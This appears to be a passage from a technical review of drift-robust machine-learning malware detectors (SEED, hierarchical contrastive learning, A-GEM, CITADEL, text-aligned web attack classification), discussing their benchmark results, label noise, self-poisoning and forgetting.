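The hierarchical method needs a fully labelled collection to start from. SEED, the system by Amalapuram and colleagues, is designed for cases where only a fifth of the older files have labels. It doesn't use a contrastive loss. For each unlabelled file, it

1. computes the embedding and keeps only the main directions of variation among stored labelled files
2. looks for labelled files within a small cosine distance, and finds the label that most of them share
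3. takes the nearest file with that label as the match, or skips the unlabelled file if none is close enough
4. trains the classifier to give both files the same prediction.

The loss for a matched pair is −log(p·q), where p and q are the two predictions. For (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), the product is 0.74 and the loss is 0.30. Two undecided predictions of (0.5, 0.5) are identical, but their loss is 0.69, so training also pushes the classifier towards confidence. Amalapuram and colleagues contrast this with methods that guess labels for unlabelled files. But a match is in effect a guessed label, and a wrong match trains the classifier to be confidently wrong.

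For later months, analysts label a fixed number of files. Amalapuram and colleagues first considered selecting the files farthest from the stored examples, much as CADE would. Most of these were benign, because benign files are more common and also change over time, and this biased the classifier. SEED therefore selects the closest files, half of them near the benign examples and half near the malicious ones. This keeps the labels balanced, but analysts may never see a new family that lies far from all the stored examples.

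The table shows how well several methods detected malware in later months, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve and averaged over those months. Scores are comparable only within a column, because random guessing would score about 0.43 on the Windows files of BODMAS and 0.10 on the two Android collections. A-GEM retrains an ordinary classifier without a contrastive loss and blocks updates that would increase its error on stored old examples.

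| Method | Older files labelled | New labels a month | BODMAS | AndroZoo | APIGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-GEM | all | all | 0.670 | 0.938 | 0.965 |
| Hierarchical contrastive | all | 100 | 0.795 | 0.879 | 0.958 |
| Hierarchical contrastive | 20% | 100 | 0.613 | 0.780 | 0.948 |
| SEED | 20% | 100 | 0.810 | 0.855 | 0.930 |

With 20 percent of the older files labelled, SEED did better than the contrastive method on BODMAS and AndroZoo but worse on APIGraph. Amalapuram and colleagues call the two comparable on APIGraph, although the contrastive method's lead there was significant in their own test (p = 0.011). Each result is an average of only three runs. SEED's advantage also depends on the labelling budget. On AndroZoo, it scored 0.839 against the contrastive method's 0.536 with 50 new labels a month, but only 0.878 against 0.847 with 250.

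The contrastive method's success on APIGraph has been attributed to the dataset's preparation, which merges measurements with similar meanings so that old and new versions of a family look more alike. This is plausible, but the three datasets also differ in size, platform and time span. CADE did worse than SEED on all three, although its BODMAS scores hardly count as evidence because the model probably failed to train. Those scores are identical to three decimal places for old and new months at three different budgets.

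### Do contrastive methods still beat simpler retraining?

A-GEM did better than the contrastive method on the Android data, but it received a label for every training file in the later months, roughly 1,900 a month on AndroZoo, while the contrastive method received 100. On BODMAS, A-GEM did worse even with all those labels. The comparison shows that ordinary retraining can work very well when labels are plentiful, but it doesn't show which method makes better use of a small number of labels.

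More recent papers disagree about the hierarchical method. *ADAPT* (2025) describes it as the state of the art for active learning with neural networks, and compares it with XGBoost's decision trees at 50 labels a month. *CITADEL*, published a few months later, describes such methods as resource-intensive and ineffective on a long-term, real-world benchmark, but keeps a supervised contrastive term in its loss to help with samples near the boundary. To learn from unlabelled apps, it randomly flips or hides some of their yes-or-no measurements and trains on the altered copies. It chooses apps for labelling by combining the classifier's confidence with closeness to the boundary and a distance measure.

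*HYDRA* (2026) also extends the contrastive approach. It represents each app by the steps within its functions and the calls between them, and pulls together the embeddings of a family's variants from different periods before performance declines. The method helps only if it can match new variants to their family, which is hardest when the family has changed a lot.

Contrastive training is still a useful component, but results since 2023 don't show that it generally outperforms simpler retraining. How much it helps depends on how many labels are available and whether new malware still resembles old malware in the chosen measurements.

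### Borrowing structure from text

An encoder could be tied to something that changes more slowly than the data, instead of following every change. The code of SQL injection attacks varies widely, but security reports keep describing them in similar words. *Improving Generalization on Cybersecurity Tasks with Multi-Modal Contrastive Learning* (Huang, Valentim and colleagues, 2026) used such descriptions to train a classifier that sorts malicious web traffic into 15 attack types but does not separate it from benign traffic.

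Huang and colleagues first train a text encoder on about 128,000 triplets of vulnerability descriptions, labelled by type of attack. They then freeze this encoder and train a second one on about 518,000 web exchanges, each consisting of a request and the server's reply. The second encoder learns to place each exchange at the same point as the description of its attack. To classify a new exchange, the system finds the nearest of 15 prototypes, each the embedding of a short phrase such as "SQL injection attack".

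The main test used attacks published from 2023 onwards, after the training data. A second test used 11,000 exchanges that language models had written, covering 11 of the types. The table gives accuracy and macro F1 in percent:

| Method | Later attacks, accuracy | Later attacks, macro F1 | Synthetic, accuracy | Synthetic, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word statistics and random forest | 65.7 | 29.8 | 16.0 | 9.0 |
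| Fine-tuned CodeBERT | 62.3 | 26.0 | 20.6 | 13.2 |
| Nearest neighbours in a general text embedding | 48.9 | 20.9 | 8.1 | 4.3 |
| Aligned with descriptions | 68.1 | 30.1 | 24.4 | 14.3 |

On later attacks, alignment raised accuracy by 2.4 points over the random forest but hardly changed macro F1, so the gain came mostly from common attack types. The 83,826 test exchanges belong to only 434 threats, so a few frequent threats could account for much of the gain. On synthetic traffic, alignment outperformed CodeBERT, a language model for code, by 3.8 points, but three quarters of its answers were still wrong.

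The results don't isolate the effect of the descriptions either, because the aligned model and CodeBERT also differ in their starting weights and decision rule. A fairer baseline would be the same traffic encoder trained on the attack labels alone. Huang and colleagues also suggest that the system could recognise a new attack type from a written description, without any examples, but this is still a proposal.

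### Wrong labels, unnoticed drift and forgetting

A detector that trains on its own predicted labels can make itself worse. Suppose it mistakes a new banking trojan for a benign app and adds it to the benign training examples. The next version places similar trojans closer to the benign apps, labels them benign with more confidence, and trains on those too. According to Chen and colleagues, later research found that DroidEvolver, which updated itself using its own labels, quickly poisoned itself in this way. *ADAPT* also trains on predicted labels and can delay the effects of drift, but it acknowledges that human labels may eventually become necessary.

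Wrong labels from outside do similar damage. SEED keeps labelled files in a memory and trains on them repeatedly, so an error can do harm for many months. When Amalapuram and colleagues flipped some of the labels in APIGraph, SEED's score for later malware fell from 0.93 to 0.85 with 10 percent flipped and to 0.46 with 40 percent. The effect was much smaller on BODMAS, perhaps because that dataset has only seven later months in which errors can accumulate.

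One remedy is to wait before storing new files, since antivirus verdicts often change in the first weeks or months. With a one-month delay, the score recovered to 0.89 when 40 percent of labels were flipped. It was still 0.88 with 80 percent flipped, which suggests that the delayed labels in the experiment were correct. Real labels may take longer to settle, and some never do.

Behaviour can also drift without changing the distances in the embedding. If a new malicious app requests the same permissions and calls the same functions as an ordinary messaging app, an encoder that receives only this information places it among the benign apps. CADE's score and the pseudo-loss are then both low, so no analyst sees the app. An attacker could cause this deliberately, a possibility that Yang and colleagues left to future work.

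A security team can partly protect itself by also having analysts label some randomly chosen apps. If 1 percent of the apps that pass as benign are malicious, a random sample of 200 has an 87 percent chance of including at least one malicious app. At 0.1 percent, the chance is only 18 percent, so random checks can reveal widespread failures but are likely to miss rare attacks.

Finally, retraining can make a detector worse at recognising earlier malware. Chen and colleagues largely avoid this by keeping all earlier training data, but they note that an antivirus company may receive hundreds of thousands of samples a day and eventually has to discard some. Detectors still need to recognise old malware because malware writers reuse code and families reappear. SEED therefore replays stored examples and restricts each update to directions that interfere little with what the model learned about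 earlier malware.

A detector can forget some malware during an update even as its average score rises. If it catches 900 of 1,000 malicious apps before the update and 930 afterwards, it may have gained 70 and lost 40, leaving customers who relied on protection against those 40 worse off. *Regression aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* measures such losses and finds that they can affect up to 3 to 6 percent of malware. Adding a training term that discourages new errors on samples the old model classified correctly roughly halved the losses, while detection over time remained strong. A team can check for such losses before each release by running both versions on the same archive of known malware and listing the files that only the old version catches.
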